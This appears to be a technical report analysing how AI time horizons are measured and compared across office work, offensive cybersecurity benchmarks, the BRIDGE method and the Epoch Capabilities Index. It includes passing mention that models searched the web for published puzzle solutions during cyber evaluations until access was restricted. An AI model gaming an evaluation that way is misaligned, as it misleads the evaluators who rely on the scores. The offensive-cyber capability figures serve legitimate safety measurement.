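Only personal care would pass METR's threshold of 0.25 per doubling. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the relation between success and length does not carry over from one part of the labour market to another. But many of the groups are small. The slope for legal work, for example, is 0.04 per tenfold increase, with a standard error of 0.32, so the true curve could be flat or much steeper than the survey average.

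### Fast doublings and slow gains

Judged by success rates, office work improved much more slowly than software, even though its doubling time is shorter. In the survey's full sample, the log-odds of success for leading systems rose by 0.41 a year. Dividing by their slope of 0.093 per doubling of task length gives 4.4 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 2.7 months. Software typically has a doubling time of four months, or three doublings a year. At a slope of 0.6, those three doublings add 1.8 log-odds on every task, more than four times the gain in the survey. Office work has the shorter doubling time only because its success rate falls so little as tasks get longer.

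Mertens and colleagues warn that a small upward shift in a nearly flat curve can produce an enormous growth rate, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. In their first release, success rates rose by 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

The horizon estimates are very unstable. The first release put the 50% horizon of leading systems at three to four hours in the second quarter of 2024, with a doubling time of 3.8 months. The coefficients from the full sample imply a horizon of about 30 hours for the same quarter and more than 1,000 hours for the summer of 2025. Even 30 hours is longer than 90% of the tasks in the survey. In the first release, raising the standard from "minimally sufficient" to "average quality" also cut the 2024 horizon from about three hours to nine minutes.

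Mertens and colleagues describe two ways automation could arrive. If success curves are steep, progress comes as a "crashing wave", and systems go quickly from failing almost all tasks of a certain length to completing almost all of them. If the curves are flat, progress is a "rising tide" that improves results on short and long tasks together. They find mostly a rising tide, since newer models succeed more often than older ones at every length, with almost the same slope. In the first release they projected that, if progress continued at the same pace, most of these tasks would reach success rates of 80 to 95% by 2029, which they consider an upper bound.

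Mertens and colleagues also offer a possible mechanism, in which a task requires a chain of steps and one fatal mistake ruins the result. The slope is then γ/σ, where γ measures how quickly the number of critical steps grows with task length, and σ measures the uncertainty in how far along the chain a system gets. They attribute the differences between occupations to γ, but a larger σ would also flatten the curve. This is the same ambiguity as in β = a·v, since γ acts like difficulty per doubling (v) and 1/σ acts like discrimination (a).

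### Three explanations for a flat curve

One explanation is that longer tasks in the survey really are no harder for AI systems, so v is close to zero. The survey's format makes this plausible. A task may take a person two weeks, but the AI system gets a 150-word description containing all the facts and writes at most 700 words. Much of the person's time may go into collecting information, waiting for colleagues or producing a long document, and the survey removes that work. The remaining work may be about equally hard whatever the task's original length, as with questions about a long film.

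The slope for computer and mathematical occupations is one-eighth of the slope on METR's software tasks, even though the two fields overlap. If the subject of the work determined the slope, the two slopes would probably be closer. The difference may instead come from how the survey tests systems, although these occupations also include work other than programming.

Errors in the task times are another possible explanation. The survey used estimates rather than timing anyone doing a task, and random errors in the estimates flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They assumed that the true slope was 1.08, a figure from METR's original data, and added random errors to their task lengths until the estimated slope fell to 0.27. The median error had to reach a factor of 5.5, which they call implausibly large.

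That simulation probably overstates the error required. It treats the raters' estimates as exact and adds errors to them, so the simulated times are much more spread out than the times in the survey. But the observed spread already includes the raters' errors, so the true times must vary less than the estimates do. If we keep the observed spread fixed and assume that errors are unrelated to true length, a median error of about 2.4 is enough. If we also start from METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling, the required median error is about 2.6. METR's figure for its own staff's estimates corresponds to a median error of about 2.1, and survey participants may well do worse.

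Even so, timing errors are unlikely to fully explain why length predicts success so weakly. For the true slope to be 0.6 per doubling, the middle 80% of true task lengths would have to fall within a fourfold range, compared with a fiftyfold range in the raters' estimates. Such a narrow range is implausible for tasks from so many occupations. If the raters' errors were as large as those of METR's staff, they would hide about half of the slope, and the true value would be about 0.16 per doubling.

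The third explanation is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, but this variation would have to be extreme to flatten the curve this much on its own. The standard deviation of difficulty would have to be about 25 log-odds to reduce a slope of 1.2 for typical tasks to 0.08. A given system would then have a success rate between 10% and 90% on only about 7% of tasks at the horizon, and would be nearly certain to succeed or fail on almost all the others. Variation in difficulty may contribute to the flat slope, but one of the other causes would have to contribute too.

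Inconsistent raters could partly explain the survey's low a. METR scores its software tasks with a program, while in the survey a single person judges each answer. If a lenient rater accepts bad answers and a strict one rejects good ones, success depends less on ability and difficulty, which lowers a.

These explanations affect forecasts differently. Errors in task length flatten the curve but don't affect the yearly gain in log-odds, because release dates are accurate. The doubling time calculated from the survey is therefore too short. Symmetric scatter in difficulty shrinks the slope and the yearly gain by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. The table applies this to the gain of 0.41 log-odds a year and adds the conversion constant for an index that rises 15 points a year.

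| Cause of the flat curve | Doubling time | Index points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Length does not affect difficulty | none, since the horizon has no meaning | none |
| Timing errors as large as those of METR's staff | 5.4 months | 6.8 |
| Timing errors large enough to hide a slope of 0.6 | 17.5 months | 22 |
| Scatter in difficulty alone | 2.7 months | 3.4 |

### Data that would separate the explanations

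The simplest check would be to time people on a random sample of the survey's tasks, at least twice per task. If two independent times for the same task agree closely, timing error is small. If they don't, their correlation shows how far the measured slope falls short of the true one. Researchers could also compare the slopes for measured and estimated times.

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, already has suitable human times. At least two junior workers completed each task without help from a language model, and a third did so if their times differed substantially. The human time is the average of the two shortest valid attempts. Each task also has an estimated market price, so researchers could fit success against time and price on the same tasks to test whether price predicts success as poorly as SWE-Lancer suggests. If time predicted success and price did not,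 SWE-Lancer's flat result would be little evidence about whether the length of freelance jobs predicts success.

Repeated attempts at each task would show how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. If a system succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, and they are all equally hard for it, two independent attempts at the same task will both succeed 36% of the time. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs implies that this figure would be 60% if the system always solved some tasks and never solved the others. Several people would have to rate each answer, because a single lenient rater could make a task look easy. The survey already has ratings of five models' answers to each example, which could show whether some examples are easy or hard for all the models, but the same person rated all five answers.

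With enough results per task, researchers could also plot difficulty against human time, as Nguyen and Fithian recommend. By their standard, difficulty should rise by at least 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of log human time, which means that time accounts for at least half of the variation in difficulty. If the line is flat but the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, they say, either difficulty is hard to predict or researchers have chosen the wrong predictor. The number of documents, the amount of missing information or the need for specialist knowledge might then predict difficulty better than time does. If the line is flat and the tasks are about equally hard, there is little variation for any predictor to explain.

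None of this fully isolates the effect of length, because long and short tasks usually differ in other ways. To isolate it, researchers would need to time people on several versions of one task, such as reconciling 5, 50 and 500 invoices under the same rules. If a system did equally well on all three, that would show that length adds no difficulty for this kind of work. If its success fell steeply as the number of invoices grew, the flat curve in the survey would have to come from the mix of tasks, the raters or the recorded times.

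## Cybersecurity: the closest test of whether doubling times agree

In cybersecurity, unlike in the office-work survey, task length clearly predicts whether AI systems succeed, so researchers can measure time horizons there. An independent researcher, a research organisation and a government institute have each done so with METR's method. They tested general-purpose models, several of which METR also tested on software. Because of this overlap, and because the two fields need related skills, cybersecurity and software should be the most likely pair of domains to share a doubling time.

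### Similar benchmarks, different human times

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) draws 552 tasks from five benchmarks. About two-thirds are command-line jobs that take people seconds or minutes. The rest come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden string of text. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the project himself, gave each model one attempt per task and allowed 15 or 25 actions on each competition puzzle.

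The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019. Peters put METR's software horizon at about ten times as long. He thought security tasks might be harder for AI systems because one wrong step can ruin an attempt with little feedback, but he also doubted his figures for how long humans take. For 40 puzzles, he used the time of the first team to solve each one in the original competition. He estimated most other times with AI help, using those 40 as a guide for the competition puzzles. A reader pointed out that first-solve times reflect the fastest team rather than a typical expert, and Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap. METR's human times, by contrast, are probably too long.

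Peters and Jack Payne later announced an extension with repeated runs, professional time estimates and two more benchmarks built from vulnerabilities in real software. In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study that closely matches this plan. It covers 291 tasks from the original five benchmarks and the two new ones, and ten security professionals helped set the human times. Lyptus's results are therefore an improved version of Peters's estimate rather than an independent check on it.

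*Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. Both models were above the two trend lines. The longer trend has little data from before 2024 because Lyptus tested only three models from that period.

Peters's five months and Lyptus's 9.8 months cover nearly the same period, yet they differ by almost a factor of two. The human times are one likely reason. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of Lyptus's study, lists ranges that look very different from Peters's:

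| Benchmark | Human times, Peters | Human times, Lyptus | Doublings covered, Peters → Lyptus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (command line) | 1–30 s | 5 s–5.6 min | 4.9 → 6.1 |
| NL2Bash (command line) | 4 s–4 min | 9.5 s–18.3 min | 5.9 → 6.9 |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' puzzles) | 10 s–10 min | 4.5–41.3 min | 5.9 → 3.2 |
| NYU CTF (university competitions) | 2 min–6 h | 35.4 min–6.8 h | 7.5 → 3.5 |
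| CyBench (global competitions) | 2 min–25 h | 37.4 min–6.3 h | 9.6 → 3.3 |

Lyptus's times for the easiest competition puzzles are about 20 times Peters's, while its longest CyBench time is a quarter of Peters's. Together, the three competition benchmarks span 13 doublings in Peters's times and 6.5 in Lyptus's. If both studies had used the same puzzles, halving the span would double v, the difficulty per doubling, so the same improvement in AI systems would produce half as many doublings. But Lyptus used fewer tasks, so part of the difference may come from which puzzles it kept.

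The weakest models also affect the long-run rate. If Peters's trend reaches 6 minutes in June 2025, a five-month doubling time puts the horizon of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at about 0.03 seconds. This is an extrapolation, since every task in his set is much longer. Lyptus's chart starts at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is about ten doublings above 0.03 seconds.

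The published summaries of Lyptus's study give no slopes for its success curves. Peters reports a McFadden pseudo-R² of 0.25 to 0.40, which shows that his curves predict success considerably better than a constant success rate would. Readers can't recover the slope from that figure, because pseudo-R² also depends on how widely the task lengths vary. Lyptus has released its data, so other researchers can fit the slopes and compare them with METR's 0.6.

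### Timed experts and 80% horizons

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has more reliable data on how long tasks take humans. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in a suite of self-contained security problems and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

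In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. The newer estimate is measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated the 80% doubling time from METR's software data, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, and got 4.2 months.

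Cyber horizons therefore took about 12% longer to double than software horizons. AISI's two estimates for cybersecurity alone, made three months apart, differ by 70%.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above the 4.7-month trend. Their exact horizons are unclear because AISI's longest task takes people 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. A model that succeeds on 97% of 12-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of about 134 hours if the slope is 0.6 and about 40 hours if it is 1.2. AISI says it can't tell whether the trend has become faster because its tasks are too short to show how quickly these models' reliability would fall as tasks get longer.

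Cybersecurity and software trends could diverge with Mythos Preview. Including the model shortens AISI's estimate of the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, although it greatly exceeded the cyber trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also puts it about seven months ahead of trend on an index of security benchmarks. But METR's software suite has too few long tasks to measure Mythos Preview well either, and a ceiling on both the software and cyber suites could create or hide a difference.

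AISI's harder tests, called cyber ranges, simulate attacks on whole networks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that one range would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI had tested earlier. This doesn't establish a 50% horizon of 20 hours, because a single range may be unusually easy or hard for its length. AISI left the ranges out of its horizon estimates because it had only two at the time.

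KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest range AISI had built by December 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but a doubling time cannot be calculated from a single solved range.

### When 50% and 80% horizons grow at different rates

Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months is for the 50% horizon, while AISI's 4.7 months is for the 80% horizon. The two horizons are 1.39/β doublings apart, so they grow at the same rate only if the slope β stays the same. If newer systems have steeper curves, the gap shrinks and the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon. The table shows what happens over two years if the 50% horizon doubles every 5.7 months.

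| Slope, start → end | Doublings of the 50% horizon | Doublings of the 80% horizon | Doubling time of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 → 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 months |
| 0.5 → 0.7 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 months |
| 0.7 → 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 7.0 months |

A modest rise in slope could account for the difference between Lyptus's figure and AISI's. AISI's eight-month estimate was the same at both success levels, which is some evidence that cyber slopes were stable in 2025. But AISI gives its later 4.7-month estimate only for the 80% horizon.

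Comparing horizons at different success rates can exaggerate the difference between domains. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for the 50% software horizon since 2024 is 89 days, or 2.9 months. Comparing that with AISI's 4.7 months for the 80% cyber horizon suggests that cyber horizons take 60% longer to double. AISI compared 80% horizons in both domains and found that cyber horizons take 12% longer.

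Changing slopes explain part of the difference between 2.9 and 4.2 months within software. Those doubling times would produce 5.8 and 4.0 doublings between o1-preview in September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a gap of 1.8. Zhao's fitted slopes fall enough between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to remove one doubling from the growth of the 80% horizon. The remaining 0.8 could come from the different sets of systems, the different periods or METR's correction in March. A fit with one shared slope, like the baseline that Nguyen and Fithian use, could not reveal a real change in slope.

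### More tokens, longer horizons

A horizon also depends on how much work an evaluator lets the system do. Evaluators usually limit this in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task in its main results. When it allowed GPT-5.3 Codex ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

That is a gain of log₂(10.5/3.1) ≈ 1.8 doublings without a new model, equivalent to ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. The extra tokens could also remove most of the apparent gap between cybersecurity and software horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had a cyber horizon of 3.2 hours with two million tokens, compared with 8 to 12 hours on METR's software tasks.

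The size of the gain is uncertain. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* indicates that Lyptus repeated only the tasks the model had failed. The model therefore had both a second chance and a larger budget on those tasks, and it could not lose its earlier successes. If attempts were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a second chance alone would lengthen the horizon by 1.5 doublings at a slope of 0.6. In METR's data, repeated runs on the same task usually have the same result, which makes a second chance worth much less. To isolate the budget's effect, Lyptus would have to repeat every task at ten million tokens, or repeat the failed ones at two million as a control.

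AISI's results are further evidence that the token budget matters. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without that limit the success rates are too high to calculate time horizons. GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at one of the six longest tasks under the limit, but solved that task on every attempt without it. On the cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected still better results with more.

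AISI finds that a larger budget helps recent models more than older ones, which should shorten the measured doubling time. If it lengthened every system's horizon by the same factor, horizons would be longer but the doubling time would not change. Suppose a larger budget adds one doubling to the horizon of a system released in late 2024 and 1.8 doublings to that of a system released 15 months later. A doubling time of 5.7 months would then fall to 4.4 months. According to The Decoder, Lyptus's researchers also think their fixed budget makes them underestimate the rate of progress.

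As with the agent programs on Project Euler, forecasters cannot predict such a gain from a single index score for the model. They need an index and a horizon measured under similar budgets, or at least budgets that change in the same way over time.

### Do the doubling times differ?

The comparison depends on which estimates are paired. Each row below pairs estimates at the same success level, from periods as close as the published figures allow.

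| Cyber estimate | Success level | Period | Cyber doubling time | Software doubling time | Cyber ÷ software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 50% | From 2019 | about 5 months | about 7 months | 0.7 |
| Lyptus | 50% | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 6.4 months | 1.5 |
| Lyptus | 50% | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 2.9 months | 2.0 |
| AISI | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 4.2 months | 1.1 |

Peters's data make progress in cybersecurity look faster than in software, while Lyptus's make it look slower, even though the two datasets share five benchmarks. The choice of human times, tasks and models therefore affects the comparison at least as much as any difference between the domains.

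AISI's comparison is the best because AISI timed some of its experts, used 80% horizons for both domains and started both trends in late 2024. Its range of 4.1 to 5.0 months for the cybersecurity doubling time includes the 4.2 months for software. But that range shows only how much the result depends on any one model. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or the small number of long tasks, so the full uncertainty is larger.

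*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's 95% intervals for the software doubling time as 5.3 to 7.3 months (162 to 223 days) since 2019 and 3.5 to 5.3 months (107 to 161 days) since 2023. Lyptus's 9.8 months is well above the first interval. However, Lyptus's long-run trend depends heavily on three early models and on human times that had changed a lot since Peters's study, which weakens this evidence of a real difference.

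The evidence doesn't show that the two doubling times differ by more than their uncertainty, but they could still differ enough to make a forecast badly wrong. With AISI's figures, horizons that start equal would differ by a factor of 1.5 after two years. With Lyptus's 5.7 months for cybersecurity and METR's 2.9 for software, they would differ by a factor of 16. For an index that rises 15 points a year, AISI's figures give 5.9 points per doubling in cybersecurity and 5.3 in software, while Lyptus's and METR's give 7.1 and 3.7.

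Some of the agreement between the two trends comes from overlap in their tasks. METR's software suite, introduced by Kwa and colleagues, includes security problems among its HCAST tasks. If security tasks made up a quarter of the suite and METR's trend were a simple average of the two domains, the measured difference in growth rates would be a quarter smaller than the true one. Most of Peters's tasks, in turn, are command-line jobs that a software engineer might also do.

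Peters considers it nearly certain that many of his tasks were in the models' training data, and he found models searching the web for published solutions before he restricted their access. If newer models have been exposed to more of these solutions, cyber horizons will appear to grow faster than they really do.

Lyptus and METR have both released their data, which makes a sharper test possible. Researchers could take the AI systems that appear in both datasets, remove the security tasks from METR's suite and count the doublings between each pair of systems in each domain, without using release dates. If the same ability drives both domains and v is equal in both, two systems three doublings apart on software should also be three doublings apart on cybersecurity. The evaluators would still need to give the systems similar token budgets in both domains, since a larger budget in one could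 add more doublings for the newer system than for the older one.

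## BRIDGE: carrying one human-time scale from software to other benchmarks

Reliable measurements of how long tasks take people are scarce outside software. BRIDGE, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, is meant to work without new ones. It estimates how hard each task is from which AI systems solve it, then converts that difficulty into minutes with a line based on METR's tasks. If the same line fits other kinds of work, a conversion constant measured on software will apply there too.

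### From pass or fail to minutes

Liu and colleagues pooled results from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's older suite | 170 software and research tasks | At least half of a system's runs succeed | One time per task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real problems reported to software projects | The repair passes the project's tests | Four broad time ranges |
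| Cybench | Security-competition puzzles | The system finds the hidden text | Time of the first team to solve it |
| MLE-bench | 38 machine-learning competitions | A valid entry, an above-median entry and a medal, each counted as a separate task | Not used |
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | An AI judge gives at least 4 out of 5 | Not used |

BRIDGE first fits one 2PL model to all the results, which estimates an ability for every system and a difficulty and a discrimination for every task. The ECI, by contrast, estimates one difficulty for a whole benchmark. Only 51% of the possible pairs of system and task had a result, but the model can be fit with missing results.

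BRIDGE next regresses the logarithm of human time on difficulty, using only METR's tasks. It then uses the fitted line to predict the human time of every other task from its difficulty. The same line converts a system's ability into a 50% horizon.

The line fits METR's tasks with an R² of 0.81. Each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26, which is 1.18 doublings, so v is about 0.85 units per doubling. Liu and colleagues take the best system from each two-month release window and find that the 50% horizon doubles about every 6 months, reaching roughly two hours for the best systems of 2025. At v = 0.85, ability grows by about 1.7 units a year.

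### The same u and v everywhere

Using one line for every benchmark gives them all the same offset u and the same difficulty per doubling v, so a system's 50% horizon, (θ − u)/v in doublings, is identical in every domain by construction. In the charts, the strongest systems have a 50% chance of success on tasks that take humans about 1.4 to 2.5 hours, but this similarity is not evidence that the horizons are really the same across domains.

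In March 2025, the leading systems succeeded half the time on desktop computer tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and on software tasks that take them about 100 minutes. A 2PL model would give both kinds of task the same difficulty, and METR's line would then predict 100 minutes for both. The predicted human time for the desktop tasks would be 50 times too long, and the horizons would no longer show the gap between the two domains.

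A different v would cause an error that grows with task length. Suppose a domain matches software at one hour but has a v of 1.7. A 4-hour task there is 3.4 units harder than a 1-hour task, so the software line would predict 16 hours for it.

BRIDGE's predictions are safest to read as software-equivalent times, meaning how long a person would need for a software task that is equally hard for AI systems. Checking whether people need that long for the benchmark task itself requires independent data on human completion times.

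### Tests against human times

On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's predicted times increase across the four ranges that annotators chose: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, 1 to 4 hours, and more than 4 hours. BRIDGE matched these ranges better than a simpler method based on raw success rates, and better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro estimating times from the task descriptions. But the two middle ranges each cover a factor of four, so this test could miss a modest shift in u. SWE-bench is also a software benchmark, so it can't show whether the line holds for other work.

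Cybench is the only test against human times in a different domain. Its first-solve times were within a factor of two of the prediction for 92.3% of puzzles, with an R² of 0.45. These figures suggest that the puzzles' solve times covered a narrow range. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 0.56 doublings, and that of the actual times is only about 0.76. Guessing the same typical time for every puzzle would then be within a factor of two about 81% of the time, which makes the 92.3% less impressive, although a few very large errors would change this calculation.

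The range is so narrow that the test provides little information about v. The percentage is consistent with 12 of 13 puzzles, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39. Even with 39 puzzles and an R² of 0.45, the slope relating predicted to actual times would have a 95% margin of error of more than a third of its value.

Liu and colleagues also left out every puzzle that no system solved, with good reason, since a 2PL model can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one without any successes. But the rule removes the puzzles most likely to contradict the line, those that people solve quickly and AI systems never do. In *Cybench* (2024), none of eight early models solved a forensics puzzle that the first human team had solved in 4 minutes, even with the puzzle split into subtasks, while at least four of them solved each of two 6-minute puzzles. If the newer systems in BRIDGE also failed on that puzzle, the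 test would have excluded it.

The agreement also depends on accepting first-solve times. If Lyptus's much longer times for the easier Cybench puzzles are closer to what a typical professional needs, BRIDGE's predictions for those puzzles are far too short, and security has a different offset from software.

### Office tasks: 15 minutes or 5 hours?

For GDPval, Liu and colleagues predict human times that cluster around 4 to 15 minutes. They treat the benchmark as having no exact times to compare with, but the professionals who wrote its tasks estimated how long they take. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 5 hours and a minimum of half an hour for the 220 published tasks. Even in the full set of 1,320, no task takes less than 15 minutes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a second set of estimates, from Snorkel AI, with a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 tasks.

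The most common predictions are therefore about 9 to 75 times shorter than these medians. Experts may overestimate their own working time, but probably not by that much. If their times are roughly right and the AI judge is sound, the offset for office work is about three to five units lower than for software. An AI system of a given ability would then manage much longer office tasks than software tasks.

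The main alternative explanation is that the judge was lenient. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare each AI system's work with a human expert's. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, with no human work for comparison. They counted a score of 4, meaning "close to meeting the requirements", as a success. A lower standard makes tasks look easier and shortens their predicted times. In the office-work survey by Mertens and colleagues, the grading standard changed the horizon about 20-fold, so it alone could account for much of the gap.

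Researchers could estimate a separate line for GDPval by regressing each task's difficulty on the experts' times. Task length seems to matter, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI systems did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Researchers would first need to grade the results more strictly, or the new u would partly reflect the judge's leniency.

For MLE-bench, Liu and colleagues predict times from under a minute to several hours for a valid entry and mostly 4 to 64 hours for a medal. This order is almost guaranteed, because every medal-winning entry is also valid and so medals can't have the higher success rate, though Liu and colleagues consider it reassuring. Comparing easy competitions with hard ones would be more informative. *MLE-bench* (2024) sorts competitions by whether an experienced engineer would need under 2 hours, 2 to 10 hours, or more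 than 10 hours to produce a sensible solution, not counting training time. Liu and colleagues used 20 competitions from the easiest group and 18 from the others, but they don't report whether the predicted times differ between the groups.

### Few systems connect the benchmarks

A shared ability scale requires systems that have attempted more than one benchmark. Of the 14 systems with METR results, six also have results on SWE-bench, one on Cybench, and none on GDPval or MLE-bench. The difficulties of office tasks are therefore linked to METR's scale mainly through SWE-bench, using newer systems that attempted both SWE-bench and GDPval.

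This chain relies on a single ability covering all the work. If developers trained the newer systems more for coding than for office tasks, ability estimates based on SWE-bench would be too high for GDPval. The systems' failures on GDPval would make office tasks look harder and longer than they are. This bias would lengthen the GDPval predictions, so it can't explain why they are so short, and the actual gap could be even larger.

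The newest METR results in the data are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Claude 4.5 Opus, which BRIDGE ranks ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, has results only on SWE-bench. The two-hour horizon for the best systems is shorter than Zhao's estimate of 218 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro on METR's newer suite.

Liu and colleagues tested how much missing results matter by deleting observed results at random. With 70% deleted, the re-estimated difficulties still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. But the real gaps are not random, because whole groups of systems never attempted certain benchmarks. A rank correlation also can't detect a uniform stretch of the scale, which is what a change in v would be. A tougher test would remove the six systems that connect METR to SWE-bench, one at a time, and check whether the predicted times change.

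### A doubling time of five or six months

BRIDGE's doubling time also depends on the direction of the regression. Liu and colleagues regress log time on difficulty, which is right for predicting how long a task of known difficulty takes. But a time horizon requires the typical difficulty of tasks of a known length, so in their general recipe for such scales, Nguyen and Fithian regress difficulty on human time and then invert the result.

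The two lines would coincide if the fit were perfect. With an R² of 0.81, the second line has a v of 0.85 × 0.81 ≈ 0.69. One unit of ability then corresponds to 1.45 doublings instead of 1.18, and the doubling time falls from 6 months to 4.9. METR's older suite gives 5.4 months for systems released from 2023 to late 2025, which lies between the two. BRIDGE broadly agrees with METR either way, but the choice of line changes the conversion constant by 23% on the same data.

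### Equal 50% horizons, unequal 80% horizons

Even if one line fit every domain, forecasts could still fail at other success rates, because BRIDGE lets discrimination vary. Liu and colleagues find markedly steeper curves for METR and SWE-bench than for MLE-bench and GDPval, and attribute this to higher discrimination. They give a discrimination of a = 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval.

An 80% chance of success means log-odds of 1.39, so the task must be 1.39/a units easier than one with even odds. In human time,

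80% length ÷ 50% length = 2.26^(−1.39/a)

For a system with a 50% horizon of two hours, this gives:

| Discrimination a | 80% length ÷ 50% length | 80% length |
|---|---|---|
| 3.92 (METR) | 0.75 | 90 min |
| 2 | 0.57 | 68 min |
| 1.10 (GDPval) | 0.36 | 43 min |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 12 min |

Two domains with discriminations of 2 and 0.5 can therefore have the same two-hour horizon at 50% success but horizons that differ by a factor of more than five at 80%. At 95%, the horizons are 36 minutes and 1 minute. If discrimination stays constant, a forecaster needs only one extra factor for each domain and success rate.

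The 80% lengths that Liu and colleagues read from their charts follow this pattern only loosely. For the strongest systems, they are 20 minutes on GDPval, 44 on SWE-bench, 54 on METR's tasks and about 66 on MLE-bench. GDPval has the shortest length, as its low discrimination would suggest, but MLE-bench has the longest despite its shallow curve. A single discrimination value (a) for each benchmark is only a rough guide, because discrimination varies between tasks within a benchmark and the charts average over 15 neighbouring tasks.

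Part of the difference in discrimination may come from scoring. For METR's tasks, Liu and colleagues reduce repeated runs to a single pass or fail. A system with a 73% chance of passing each of eight independent runs will pass at least half of them 96% of the time, so this scoring makes the curve look steeper. The real effect is smaller because METR's repeated runs usually give the same result. On GDPval, inconsistent decisions by the AI judge would make the curve look flatter.

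These curves are also much steeper than METR's. Even with the lower v, a·v for METR's tasks is about 2.7 log-odds per doubling, compared with METR's 0.6. BRIDGE's curves are steeper because it plots success against predicted time, which removes the scatter among tasks that take people equally long. If METR's tasks were spread evenly over their range of about 17 doublings, an R² of 0.81 would leave a scatter of about 6 log-odds among tasks of equal length, and averaging over it would lower the slope to about 0.7. So the 0.75 in the table applies to tasks whose difficulty for AI systems is already known. For software tasks chosen by their measured human time, the 80% length is closer to a quarter of the 50% length.

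### Does exponential growth imply a straight line?

Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the straight line. They treat ability as the logarithm of capability because the log-odds of success rise in proportion to ability. If capability grows exponentially, ability rises linearly over time. So does the logarithm of METR's horizon, which also grows exponentially. Ability must then be linear in the logarithm of the horizon and, because ability and difficulty share a scale, difficulty must be linear in the logarithm of human time.

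The algebra works for the range of lengths that horizons have passed through, but the first premise alone does not relate difficulty to human time. If ability rose steadily while difficulty grew with the square of log time, horizons would still lengthen, but each doubling would take longer than the last. The argument therefore depends on METR's exponential trend. METR calculates its horizons with a curve that already assumes difficulty is linear in log time, so using the trend to prove linearity is circular. The trend can look straight even where the true relation bends, as it seems to between 2 and 30 minutes.

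The regression doesn't depend on this argument because it relates difficulty to human time task by task and uses no release dates. Its R² of 0.81 is therefore evidence for a roughly straight line on METR's tasks, whatever the trend over time.

Even if both premises were true, they would not justify using METR's line for other benchmarks. The line applies only to the domain that supplied the horizon trend. If the same ability drove a second domain whose horizon doubled half as often, the same reasoning would give that domain a straight line too, but v would be twice as large.

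## The Epoch Capabilities Index: does five points equal one doubling?

BRIDGE ties its difficulty scale to the time humans take on each task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) contains no human times, so an ECI score has to be converted before it can be read as a task length. The best-known conversion treats five ECI points as one doubling of METR's time horizon.

### One capability per system, two numbers per benchmark

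In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each AI system has a single capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Together they predict the system's score, as a fraction between 0 and 1:

log-odds of expected score = α(C − D)

This is the 2PL model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and the slope α is the benchmark's discrimination. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

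| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

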